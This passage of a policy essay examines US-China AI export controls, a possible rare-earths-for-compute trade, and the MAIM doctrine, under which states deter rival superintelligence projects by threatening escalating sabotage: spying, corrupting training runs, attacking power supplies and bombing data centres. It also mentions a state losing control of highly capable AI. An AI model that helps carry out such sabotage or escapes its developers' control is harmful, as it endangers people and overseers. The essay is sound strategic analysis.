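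The two sides also have little to offer each other in a negotiation. The United States has no general control on models to lift, and China's draft would barely inconvenience Americans, so an offer to withdraw it would be worth little to them.

Promises about models would also be hard to check. Customs records show whether magnets have left a port, but an API customer may misstate its purpose, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a laboratory has privately shared its weights.

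A trade of rare earths for computing power is therefore more likely than a trade of one country's models for the other's. China's October 2025 controls already linked the two by calling for case-by-case review of rare-earth exports used to make advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. If the truce lapses on 10 January, China can apply that clause again, five weeks before existing data centres must comply with the American computing rule. This link is the most likely cause of further escalation, but also the most promising basis for a deal, because each side has something the other badly wants.

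Cui Fan has suggested three devices from trade negotiations that could help. In a standstill, both sides promise not to add restrictions during talks. A rollback removes existing restrictions step by step, and a ratchet stops either side from bringing them back. A standstill would have delayed China's October draft and the American rule in November. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of breaking the two sides' "common understandings" with that rule. No published text from the summits contains a promise to stop adding AI controls. The ministry also condemned the rule as "long-arm jurisdiction", which is hard to reconcile with China's own attempt to license magnets made in other countries.

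### Sabotage as a further step

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicted that states would go beyond legal controls and sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects. It called the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI.

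The three authors argue that a state that built AI far more capable than people could dominate its rivals, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore try to stop such a project before it was finished. They could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then attack power supplies and finally bomb data centres. Because large projects are vulnerable, each state would expect sabotage and hold back. To keep this deterrence stable, the authors want governments to make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection.

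Events in 2026 make parts of this more plausible. Both governments treat leadership in AI as a security matter, and some supporters of American chip controls believe that self-improving AI could give one country a decisive lead within months. Models like Mythos should also make sabotage easier, since data centres run on software with flaws that such models could help find. No government has publicly accused another of disrupting a training run, but this is weak evidence that none has done so, because a careful saboteur would make the damage look like an ordinary fault.

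Critics doubt that the threat would work. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that states can't reliably tell how close a rival is to success. Satellites can detect a large data centre but not a better algorithm. A government could miss a real breakthrough, or it could attack because of a false alarm.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also doubtful, as Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate if attacked, so a rival that doesn't attack has less to fear. Under MAIM, a country may be attacked merely for making progress, and its rival has a reason to strike early. The damage may also be temporary, because a laboratory that keeps a copy of its weights elsewhere can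 resume training once it finds enough chips.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered such criticism in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence is better than the alternatives. That is a reasonable argument against an open race, but it doesn't settle when a state should act. Laboratories already use AI to write code and speed up research, and there is no agreed point at which this becomes the self-improvement that would justify an attack.

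Export controls could make sabotage more or less likely. With fewer chips, China is further from any breakthrough that would alarm Washington. But a wider gap gives China a stronger motive to interfere with American projects. Controls also take away milder options. Washington can press a data centre in Malaysia to drop a Chinese customer, but it has fewer ways, short of an attack, to stop a laboratory in China that trains on Huawei chips.
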